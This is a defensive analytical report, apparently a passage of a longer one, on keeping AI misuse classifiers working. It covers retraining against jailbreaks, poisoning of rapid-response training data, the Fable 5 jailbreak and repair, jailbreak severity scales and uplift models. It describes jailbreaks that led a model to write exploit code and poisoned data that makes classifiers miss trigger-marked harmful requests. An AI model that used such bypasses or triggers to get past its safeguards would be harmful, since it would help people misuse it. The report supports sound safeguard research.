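Peng and colleagues retrained a classifier that reads only the request, because such a classifier can block a request with little delay. A developer could also retrain a probe. Cunningham and colleagues found that, at a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, probes were about as robust as fine-tuned classifiers to a fixed set of jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

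A probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token (a word or part of a word). A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many. A probe has few weights of its own, so it should also be quick to retrain.

Using a probe would reduce time by less than it reduces computing. Training takes six hours of Sangfor's 16-hour round, and a developer with a probe would still have to generate and check the examples. Cunningham and colleagues' comparison used known jailbreaks, so it does not show whether a probe learns to detect a new jailbreak from a few examples as well as a larger classifier does.

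### Remembering earlier jailbreaks

A model trained on new examples can lose some of what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If this happened to a misuse classifier, retraining it to block one jailbreak would let through another that it used to block.

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) updated a small classifier on ten types of jailbreak, one at a time, with about 50 examples of each. After each update, the classifier blocked all 50 held-out attempts of the type it had just learned. When they stopped training early to save time, the average share blocked fell to 98%, and the lowest result was 86%. They conclude that the classifier also retained what it had learned about earlier jailbreaks, but they tested each version only on the newest type, so the results do not show whether the tenth version still blocked the first type.

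The F1 score measured whether the classifier kept its accuracy on ordinary prompts. It falls when a classifier misses harmful inputs or blocks harmless ones. Updating a small set of added weights gave an F1 of 85%, compared with 80% for retraining all the weights.

The 80% is suspect because a classifier that blocked every prompt would also score an F1 of 80% on this test set, if harmful prompts are the class being scored. The set had 640 harmful prompts and 314 harmless ones. The fully retrained versions scored 80% after all ten types of jailbreak and blocked 100% of the jailbreaks, so they may have learned to block everything. Even a classifier with an F1 of 85% could miss 15% of the harmful prompts and block about 30% of the harmless ones.

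Sangfor's results are better evidence on forgetting, because Ming and colleagues tested every version on every threat. The table shows F1 scores on traffic related to each of six threats, listed in the order Sangfor added them.

| Threat | Before any update | After its own update | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak technique A | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
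| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Jailbreak technique B | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Jailbreak technique C | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

No threat's final score was more than a point below its score just after the update for that threat. Scores on six general safety benchmarks also stayed level or rose slightly. Sangfor probably avoided forgetting because each round starts again from the same base model and includes the data retained from every earlier round, instead of training the latest version further. This takes more computing as the data grows, which is one reason Sangfor discards some of the easy samples.

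Updating a classifier may improve its scores on known jailbreaks but make the next jailbreak easier, and a test of earlier jailbreaks would not reveal that harm. The extra training stage in the fifth round raised the classifier's scores on all five threats it had learned by then, but its score on technique C, which it had not yet trained on, fell from 73.2 to 68.7. This evidence comes from a single comparison.

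### Poisoned examples

Rapid response trains a classifier on attackers' prompts, some of which may be designed to corrupt it. Huang and colleagues showed that poisoning 1% of the training data could make the updated classifier block up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless query, or miss up to 96% of harmful requests containing a signal the attacker chose. Proliferation makes this worse because it generates several more examples from each poisoned one.

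Both kinds of damage are easy to overlook. In tests that each targeted one academic subject, the poisoned classifiers blocked 78% of harmless questions on that subject on average, but under 5% of questions on others, so an overall false-positive rate might barely move. The missed requests are even harder to find, because the classifier behaves normally unless the signal is present, and the developer does not know what the signal is.

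Huang and colleagues tried two countermeasures:

- A language model screened each incoming jailbreak before proliferation. It wrongly rejected 3.8% of the clean examples and let through 10.3% of the poisoned ones, and for one type of poisoning it let through 24.1%.
- A model with special training against manipulation wrote the variants. In an attack that targeted questions about law, this cut false positives on those questions from 98% to 0%.

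The second result is impressive, but Huang and colleagues used fixed attacks and expect attackers who adapt to the countermeasure to do much better. They argue that a rapid response system cannot adapt quickly, generalise well and resist manipulated data all at the same time.

Sangfor's staff must confirm each threat before retraining starts, which takes about two hours of a 16-hour round. Ming and colleagues say they keep this step because it makes the system hard to poison. Starting every round from the base model also makes a bad update easier to undo, as long as Sangfor removes the data behind it before the next round.

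Scheduled retraining on a classifier's own labels has the same weakness. It worked for Piet and colleagues because drift was slow, but an attacker who is trying to corrupt the data has no reason to change slowly.

### Checks before an update goes live

An update replaces the whole classifier, so the developer has to repeat more than the test that failed.

Testing a retrained classifier on the complete system starts with the jailbreak it was retrained to block, using new harmful requests and altered wording. The block rate of over 99% reported for Fable 5's new classifier comes from this kind of test. The test prompts should not come from the model that wrote the training variants, or the classifier may pass by recognising that model's writing style.

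The number of attempts limits how much risk reduction a passed test can demonstrate. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is about 3/n. Zero successes in 100 attempts, the size of each test set in RapidResponseBench, therefore supports a risk reduction factor of only about 33. A factor of 100 requires about 300 attempts with no successes, and more in practice, because attempts with the same jailbreak are not independent. Even then, the factor applies only to that jailbreak and its close variants.

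Someone also has to attack the retrained classifier and adapt to what it blocks, as the UK AI Security Institute did in repeated rounds with OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards. A full exercise like that takes too long to repeat for every update, but an automated attacker could run for a few hours each time.

When rerunning earlier jailbreaks, the developer should check each result separately, since an average could hide a jailbreak that works again. Sangfor's release rule is a good starting point. It requires a new version to score at least 95 on the new threat and to drop by no more than five points from the previous version on any earlier threat. But under this rule, the score on a threat that started at 95 when Sangfor added it could fall to 70 over the next five updates. A fixed minimum score for each threat would prevent that.

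The developer should choose harmless queries with as much care, drawing them from sources outside the training data. Reporting the results by subject would also expose the targeted blocking that Huang and colleagues produced, so the developer should do that too. The queries should include harmless requests in the style of the new jailbreak and legitimate requests close to the forbidden ones. Anthropic publishes detailed examples of the uses that each of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers covers, and a similar list could serve as a test set. Showing that the false-positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless queries with no false alarms.

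The threshold needs to be set on data that was not used for training. Peng and colleagues reset it on the training set, where a classifier usually performs better than it will on new traffic. A developer who does the same may find that the live system refuses more than intended, and may then loosen the threshold and let jailbreaks through again.

All these checks take time, and the jailbreak keeps working until the update goes live. After one example, regex filters stopped most attacks that used a known strategy, although they were weak against altered versions. In the meantime, a developer could therefore check a regex filter against harmless traffic and release it within hours, then replace it once the retrained classifier has passed all the tests.

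## The Claude Fable 5 classifier repair of June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government cut off access to the model because of one reported jailbreak. The model returned only after Anthropic retrained a misuse classifier in June 2026 to block that jailbreak.

### Three days online

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The same day, it gave a small group of trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night to share a report that its researchers had got past the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

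Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later confirmed that the bypass had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The order used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script to detect the cutoff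 and lost access at 9:59 p.m.

The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### How long each step took

| Step | Known dates | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the bypass | Amazon called officials on 11 June, two days after release | When Amazon's researchers first succeeded, and whether anyone else had |
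| Stopping its use | Anthropic switched Fable 5 off on 12 June, about a day after Amazon's call | |
| Fixing the classifier | A retrained version existed by 30 June | When training began and ended |
| Verifying the fix | Government researchers had tested it by 30 June | When they tested it, for how long and with how many attempts |
| Getting permission | The government lifted the controls after 18 days | When Anthropic first presented the new classifier for approval |
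| Restoring access | 1 July, one day after permission | |

The exposure window runs from when misusers can get a working jailbreak until a fix is deployed. It could have lasted three weeks if Fable 5 had stayed online. Because Anthropic suspended the model four days after release, nobody could use the bypass on it for more than those four days. The rest of the repair took place while the model was offline.

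Amazon's researchers may have found the bypass in under three days, or they may have had longer, since Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and could have had Fable 5 before launch. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, could not establish whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative or because the government had asked for feedback.

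Nolan relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass, though Semafor could not say what evidence the government had. Anthropic told Semafor that officials had not raised Chinese access with the company. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. On 12 June it could therefore have searched the traffic since launch for earlier uses of the bypass, but neither its statement that day nor its later account of the repair mentions such a search.

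The 18 days between suspension and approval cover the fix, the verification and the wait for permission, but outsiders cannot tell how long each took. Sangfor's automated system retrains its classifier in 16 to 24 hours, so training may have been a small part of the total. Verification probably overlapped with the wait for permission. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic for weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

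### What Anthropic claims for the new classifier

Anthropic says the retrained classifier blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It adds that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

A block rate above 99% corresponds to a risk reduction factor above 100, but only against this one technique. Anthropic has not said whether it measured the rate over the 300 or more attempts needed to demonstrate such a factor. It also has not given a separate rate for altered versions of the technique, which were harder to block in the benchmark by Peng and colleagues.

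The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledges the increase but does not say how large it is, so outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier learned to recognise the technique or blocks more of everything that resembles it. Resetting the blocking threshold after the update, as Peng and colleagues did, would have removed this ambiguity.

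Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had little reason to flatter the company, since its own department imposed the controls. But the wording is Anthropic's, and if CAISI does think so highly of the old safeguards, its view is hard to reconcile with the department's decision to cut off access to the model.

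Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the repair as a single filter tuned to block one technique.

### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

To see how the margin works, suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, with clearly harmful requests at about 0.9 and ambiguous ones starting at 0.6. A developer with no margin would block everything above 0.6, while one with a wide margin might block everything above 0.3. If a jailbreak lowers every score by 0.25, requests that would have scored up to 0.85 get through without the margin, including most of the ambiguous ones. With the margin, only requests that would have scored up to 0.55 get through, and those were probably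 harmless anyway. A stronger jailbreak that lowers scores by 0.65 gets even clearly harmful requests past both thresholds.

Process engineers do something similar when they set a tank's high-level trip well below the rim. The pump stops more often than it needs to, but a sensor that reads slightly low doesn't cause a spill.

Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones. It classes every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor.

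The list of blocked uses that Anthropic published in early July makes that classification harder to accept for one part of Amazon's report. Anthropic classes finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find as low-risk work, which overlaps with the margin. It classes developing exploits as high-risk work and says it blocks automatic exploit generation. The code that Fable 5 wrote to demonstrate an exploit seems to belong in the high-risk group. Anthropic's case that the bypass was minor therefore depends less on where the classifier's boundary lay than on how little the code would have helped an attacker.

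### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Its Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the openly available Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. It had argued on 12 June that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry if applied as a general standard.

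Government officials described the bypass as a threat but published no technical account of it. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a "highly credible" partner of both sides had found a jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat, because none reached the level of Mythos.

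Amazon has not explained its view. Its spokesperson said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to raise a false alarm.

Outside opinions mostly favour Anthropic, but few people have seen the evidence. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents and that the model had done the kind of work defenders need from it. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also calls the bypass minor at most but acknowledges very limited knowledge of the specifics. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security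 while the model was still offline, describes the severity as contested and attributes the dispute to the lack of any standing government process for assessing it.

The two sides may have been judging different things. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers little they didn't already have. It cannot show how much further the same technique would have gone with harder targets, which would matter most to an official worried about Mythos-level hacking. Settling the question would take a test of the technique on tasks only Mythos can do. CAISI may have run one, but nobody has published the results.

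### Grading jailbreaks

After the suspension, Anthropic proposed a scale for grading such findings, which it drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak receives a score on four criteria:

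- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

The sum of the four scores sets a provisional level. Graders can raise the level, for example if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak combines with another open one, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

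Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes some of Anthropic's worked examples. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. In another example, a jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been severe before the flaw became public in December 2021. The same jailbreak gains an attacker nothing today because every scanner detects the flaw.

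If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's bypass would presumably score zero for capability gain and rate CJS-0, the level for findings that need no urgent response. That rating would support Anthropic's position in the dispute that led to the scale. The scale could still be sound, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities probably is less urgent, but the result depends on who runs the comparison and on which tasks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that developers have an incentive to understate severity when they grade jailbreaks of their own models. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for several of these developers, and he reports that the developers contest severity and set the timetable for fixes themselves.

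Response times are the weakest part of the proposal. In its account of the repair, Anthropic made a commitment only for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one being used to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. It promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity, and to set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It gave no deadline for finishing a fix and no times for less severe jailbreaks. Confirming the severity can take a long time, as the argument over Amazon's report showed, and the jailbreak may keep working in the meantime.

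Anthropic also opened a reporting channel on HackerOne for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as more open than its paid bounty for biology jailbreaks. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the channel pays nothing, so it may attract fewer serious searches for jailbreaks than the biology bounty.

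The Frontier Model Forum has since released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware finds it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though nobody has confirmed that Anthropic, a founding member, helped write it. Graders give four scores from zero to three, two for how serious a jailbreak is and two for how likely attackers are to find and use it. Capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest, which should keep an easily found but nearly useless jailbreak from getting a high total. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

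CNAS proposes other criteria, including depth, which is whether a jailbreak works only for a single exchange or also throughout a long task that the model carries out by itself. Depth would have mattered here because a few vulnerabilities and one short demonstration are much less than a complete attack.

### Loosening the biology classifier

Maintenance can also make a classifier less strict. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. It knew the block would frustrate doctors, students and ordinary users, but estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the release by weeks or months.

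Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the classifier revision that the company released on 7 August. Staff rewrote the rules that the classifier learns from, setting out harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the system passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

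Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. It doesn't report a miss rate or any new attempts to jailbreak the classifier. A smaller margin leaves attackers less to overcome, so a risk reduction factor measured in June would not automatically hold after August. Similarly, a plant that raised a tank's trip level to avoid nuisance shutdowns would have to recalculate and retest the safety function before claiming the same risk reduction.

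Anthropic has loosened its cybersecurity blocks for particular customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on ten multistage hacking challenges with five attempts at each. For customers without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. For verified defenders, they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. For approved teams that simulate attacks, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Because the classifier lets nearly everything through for these teams, the misuse risk from them depends mainly on how well Anthropic checks its customers' identities.

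### What one repair can show

The Fable 5 case shows that a developer can retrain a classifier against a known technique, have a government body test it, and return the model to service within three weeks. It also shows that repairing a narrow gap can have drawbacks for legitimate users. The bypass came to light within three days of launch, although testers had already attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours, so extensive testing before release does not guarantee that no bypass will be found soon afterward.

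One bypass is very weak evidence of how often new ones will be found. If it was the only one anyone found in the four days Fable 5 was online, the 95% confidence interval for the discovery rate runs from about one every five months to more than one a day. That range assumes that no other bypass went unreported, and this one became public only because the government intervened.

The repair time is also hard to generalise from. Anthropic's most prominent product was switched off and the Commerce Department was waiting for results, so the fix presumably got more staff and attention than a routine report would. Anthropic also had a written report of the technique from skilled researchers, which a developer that notices odd traffic does not have. On the other hand, negotiation may have taken up most of the 18 days. The time needed to fix one narrow bypass also does not indicate how long Anthropic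 would need to fix a universal jailbreak, which might exploit a weakness that more training examples cannot remove.

Fable 5 held up well in FAR.AI's July tests. This is evidence that the safeguards as a whole were strong after the repair, but not that this particular fix is durable, because the tests did not examine it separately.

Better estimates would need dates for each step of many repairs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to collect and grade jailbreak reports, then publish the number and severity of each model's jailbreaks and how long the developer took to fix them. Those figures would help estimate how often classifiers fail and how long repairs take, as similar records do for valves.

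## How long a working jailbreak can stay open before harm follows

A developer has to compare the time it takes to fix a jailbreak with the time an attacker needs to get all the help a harmful project requires from the model. A two-week repair is quick when the attacker needs three months of help, but it comes too late if one answer is enough.

### Slow harms and fast harms

An untrained person trying to develop a biological weapon would probably fail repeatedly and come back to the AI with new questions for months, while someone planning a simpler attack may need only a few answers.

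Clymer and colleagues build their safety case around slow harms. In their example, a novice can use at most three answered requests a day, because the rest of the day goes into other work on the project. The table applies that rate to projects of invented sizes to show how much of the necessary help an attacker could collect before a fix closes the jailbreak.

| Answers the project needs | Fix after 1 day | Fix after 7 days | Fix after 30 days |
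|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 90 | 3% | 23% | 100% |
| 270 | 1% | 8% | 33% |

Even if the repair takes a month, the attacker with the largest project gets only a third of the answers they need, but no repair is fast enough to stop an attacker who needs only one. The row for 15 answers is optimistic, since an attacker who needs so few would probably collect them all in one afternoon.

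Attackers also keep the help they have already collected. Someone who got a third of the help they need through one jailbreak needs only two more month-long openings, and can wait for them. A developer who compares each repair time separately with the length of the project would miss this accumulation.

Tests by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, suggest that some attackers could get what they need in less than a day. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026. They used two of the platforms to plan an attack with an explosive device and the other two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. All four platforms triggered safeguards, including refusals and account suspensions, but the investigators still got usable information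 from each in under 12 hours of testing.

GAO judged the plans largely viable. But the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, and GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance. If an attacker worked that quickly without a break, even Sangfor's 16-hour retraining round would finish too late.

When harm is this fast, the developer can prevent it only between the time the attacker gets the model's help and the time they use it. An attacker with a plan still has to buy materials or gain access to a site, and meanwhile the developer may find the conversation in its traffic review and report the user to the police, a step Clymer and colleagues include among their safeguards. This period is shorter if the model does the work itself, as it could in a cyberattack. Clymer and colleagues concede that their safety case is hard to justify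 where a few requests could cause significant harm, and they leave fast harms as an open question.

### Measuring the effort that safeguards cost

For slow harms, the developer in the safety case measures how much time the safeguards add for an attacker. Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps of one route to harm. Red-team members then try to get the model to answer them, in any order and with any input they like. The developer grades each response from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards).

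Each member's results form an effort curve, which plots the number of requests answered against the time spent getting past the safeguards. The developer combines these curves and extends them beyond the testing period.

The curves should overstate what the likely attacker can do. Clymer and colleagues assume this attacker has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on the attempt. Red-team members should be more skilled and have at least the same resources, including access to jailbreaks that people share or sell online. The developer pays them when they succeed and makes sure they don't own its shares.

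Account bans would interrupt the testing, so the developer tells red-team members when the system would have banned them, adds time to their totals, and lets them continue. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the cost of finding a first universal jailbreak, which resembles one point on an effort curve. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough for a jailbreak that worked in every domain tested, and $24 was enough in cybersecurity alone. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below $14,000, but even that is less than half of the novice's maximum budget. However, the estimates assume the attacker has FAR.AI's own tools, which a novice would not have.

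### Turning effort into risk

The uplift model converts these curves into expected damage. The yearly risk is the number of attempts, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage that a success causes. The chance of success depends on how long the attacker keeps trying, so the model averages over the time that different people are willing to spend. For an assistant with safeguards, the risk is

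R(post) = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage per success, p_post(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds, and f(t) describes how attempts vary in length. The uplift is the risk that the assistant adds:

U = R(post) − R(none)

R(none) is the risk if the developer does not release the assistant. To get p_post, the developer takes the success curve for the same assistant without safeguards, p_pre, and delays it:

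p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests an attacker makes per day without safeguards, so r requests would take r/Q days. E(r), which comes from the effort curves, is the extra time needed to get those requests past the safeguards. With safeguards, the attacker makes the same progress but takes E(r) longer.

Suppose that 100 people a year each spend 90 days on an attempt to cause harm. Without the assistant, 0.1% of them succeed. With an unguarded assistant, 2% succeed. With a safeguarded assistant, they spend 60 of the 90 days evading the safeguards and get only as far as they would in 30 days with the unguarded one, so 0.3% succeed. The expected numbers of successes are 0.1, 2 and 0.3 a year, so the assistant adds 1.9 a year without safeguards and 0.2 with them.

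The published formula for R(none) must contain a misprint. It uses p_pre, but the definitions introduce a separate curve, p_none, for the case without an assistant, and none of the equations use it. In this example, the printed formula gives an uplift of 0.3 − 2 = −1.7 successes a year, which would mean that releasing the assistant prevents attacks. Safeguards can only delay attackers in this model, so a developer using the printed formula would never get a positive uplift and would clear every assistant for release.

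Even with the correct curve, some of the model's assumptions are false, according to Clymer and colleagues, though a developer can choose cautious versions of all of them. For example, the model assumes that attempts are independent and spread evenly over the year, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order whether or not they meet safeguards. Experts also have to estimate a, D and the success curves, and nobody has good data on how many people attempt such misuse.

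### Patching every 24 hours

The hypothetical developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours. It trains them on jailbreaks identified by the output classifier, reported online or submitted through a bounty. Sangfor's rounds of 16 to 24 hours suggest that a company can retrain a classifier this often.

Daily patching would limit how many answers an attacker gets from each jailbreak. At three answers a day, a project that needs 90 answers would need about 30 different jailbreaks, assuming the developer notices each one on the day an attacker first uses it and the patch also stops altered versions.

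Patching is hard to test realistically because a red team works faster than a real attacker. Someone pursuing a slow project might get three useful answers from a universal jailbreak before the next patch, while a red-team member using the same jailbreak could get the whole set of requests answered in that time. This would make the safeguards look worse than they are. The developer in the safety case therefore patches during the test after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

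If the red team rarely finds a jailbreak, the test includes too few patches to show how well patching works. Clymer and colleagues suggest a separate evaluation for this case. The developer edits each jailbreak to make many variants and gives them to different red-team members, as though each member had found one. This makes the estimate less dependent on luck, but the variants all come from the same few jailbreaks, so the test provides little evidence of how well patching would work on an unrelated one.

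### If the safeguards suddenly fail

The safety case also has to cover a universal jailbreak that the developer cannot patch. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, attempts begin at random times, and on a chosen day the safeguards stop working completely. From then on, every attacker advances as fast as they would with an unguarded assistant, and those already partway through keep their progress.

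Risk rises gradually after a jailbreak appears, because an attacker who finishes a week later did most of the work while the safeguards still held. It keeps rising as attackers get more of their help without safeguards, then levels off at a higher value. In the published run, risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so Clymer and colleagues judge the developer's one-month deadline to respond short enough.

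The paper calls the one-month grace period arbitrary, and the three months come from example parameters in what it describes as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The pseudo-code printed with the simulation also seems to count progress made before the jailbreak twice. If the real code does the same, the error would be on the safe side, because it would overstate the risk and make the crossing appear earlier.

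The result depends most on how long attempts take. The model includes only attempts of more than two weeks. If a few days of unguarded help were enough, the risk would climb within days, and Clymer and colleagues say that one month would then be too slow. Their equations refer to "PPP synthesis", presumably the making of potential pandemic pathogens, so a long project is a reasonable assumption for the harm they had in mind, but a poor one for the attacks that GAO's investigators planned.

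The starting level of risk matters too. In the example above, a complete failure would raise the uplift from 0.2 to 1.9 successes a year. If it rose in a straight line over 12 months, it would pass a threshold of 0.5 after about two months and a threshold of 0.3 after three weeks. A one-month response would be fast enough only for the higher threshold. A developer who releases a model with a risk just under the threshold therefore has little time for repairs.

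Clymer and colleagues also assume that the jailbreak does not change the number or timing of attempts. This is the simulation's least cautious assumption, because news of a working jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. They are more cautious in assuming that the failed safeguards provide no protection at all, since real safeguards may still slow attackers down or get some of them banned after a jailbreak.

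The three-month and one-month periods may not start on the same day. The three months start when the jailbreak appears, while the safety case's main claim gives the developer one month from identifying the rising risk. On that reading, the developer in the simulation has two months to notice the jailbreak, and if it takes longer, a repair that uses the full month will finish too late. A footnote instead counts the time to notice as part of the month, which is a much harder target. A developer who adopts the argument would have to decide which definition to use.

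### Three policies for a deployed model

Clymer and colleagues turn the model into three policies:

- **Test before release.** The developer releases the assistant only if its estimated risk is below the threshold.
- **Test continuously afterwards.** Red-team members can search for months, watch the internet for new jailbreaks and buy any that a novice could afford.
- **Correct within a month.** If an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold, the developer improves the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access.

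The safety case relies on the developer restricting access when no repair works. A developer can switch off a model without understanding the jailbreak, and Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within about five hours of the government's order. Being willing to restrict access is harder, because it loses customers over a risk that may not have harmed anybody yet. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response before release, much as plants hold emergency drills.

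Continuous testing supports the one-month limit. Each evaluation has to show that the risk will stay below the threshold for another month even if the safeguards suddenly fail. If testing stops, that assurance runs out after a month. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary by the AI Security Institute, one of the organisations behind the safety case, suggests a jailbreak bounty as one source of a continuous signal of risk. Bounty campaigns with long gaps between them would not provide one.

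### When a plant loses a safety function

HSE notes that the risk reduction credited to a safety function assumes a test interval and a repair time. A plant that exceeds either has less protection than calculated.

In the earlier example, the added safety function reduces the distillation column's rupture rate by a factor of 100. Without it, the column would rupture 0.001 times a year, and an outage of the function would use up the whole year's allowance of 0.00001 ruptures in less than four days. An operator willing to use only a tenth of the allowance on the outage has about nine hours to restore the function.

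For a longer repair, the operator has to stop the column or add a compensating measure, temporary protection that makes up for the missing function. For example, a worker could watch the pressure and close a valve by hand. One person is unlikely to be reliable enough to replace a function that reduces risk by a factor of 100, so the operator may need several measures or a shorter outage.

An overdue proof test is less urgent than a known fault, because the safety function probably still works and the operator can recalculate its risk reduction factor for the longer interval. A developer whose red-team exercise is late cannot make a similar calculation, because it has no reliable estimate of how often people find jailbreaks.

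Harm at the column follows a demand within minutes, so the operator has far less time than the three months in the simulation. The developer of a misuse classifier that guards against fast harms has similarly little time. An unfixed universal jailbreak effectively puts the classifier out of service for anyone who has it, so a developer who knows of one needs a compensating measure the same day. The developer could lower the blocking threshold, add a text filter, send the affected topics to a weaker model or limit them to verified customers.

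CNAS lists interventions in order of increasing severity: patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, requiring identity checks, and cutting off public access. It recommends a stronger and faster response to a more serious jailbreak, and says governments can help protect the systems that attackers would probably target. Protecting those systems still works after an attacker has the model's answers.

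Developers also have to test compensating measures. Lowering the classifier's threshold does little against a jailbreak that makes harmful requests score as harmless, and identity checks don't stop misuse by a verified customer or by someone who has taken over a verified account.

### What developers and the EU have committed to

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers that have published a framework for managing severe risks. Anthropic's current framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers and to assess jailbreaks continually using red teams, bounties and threat intelligence.

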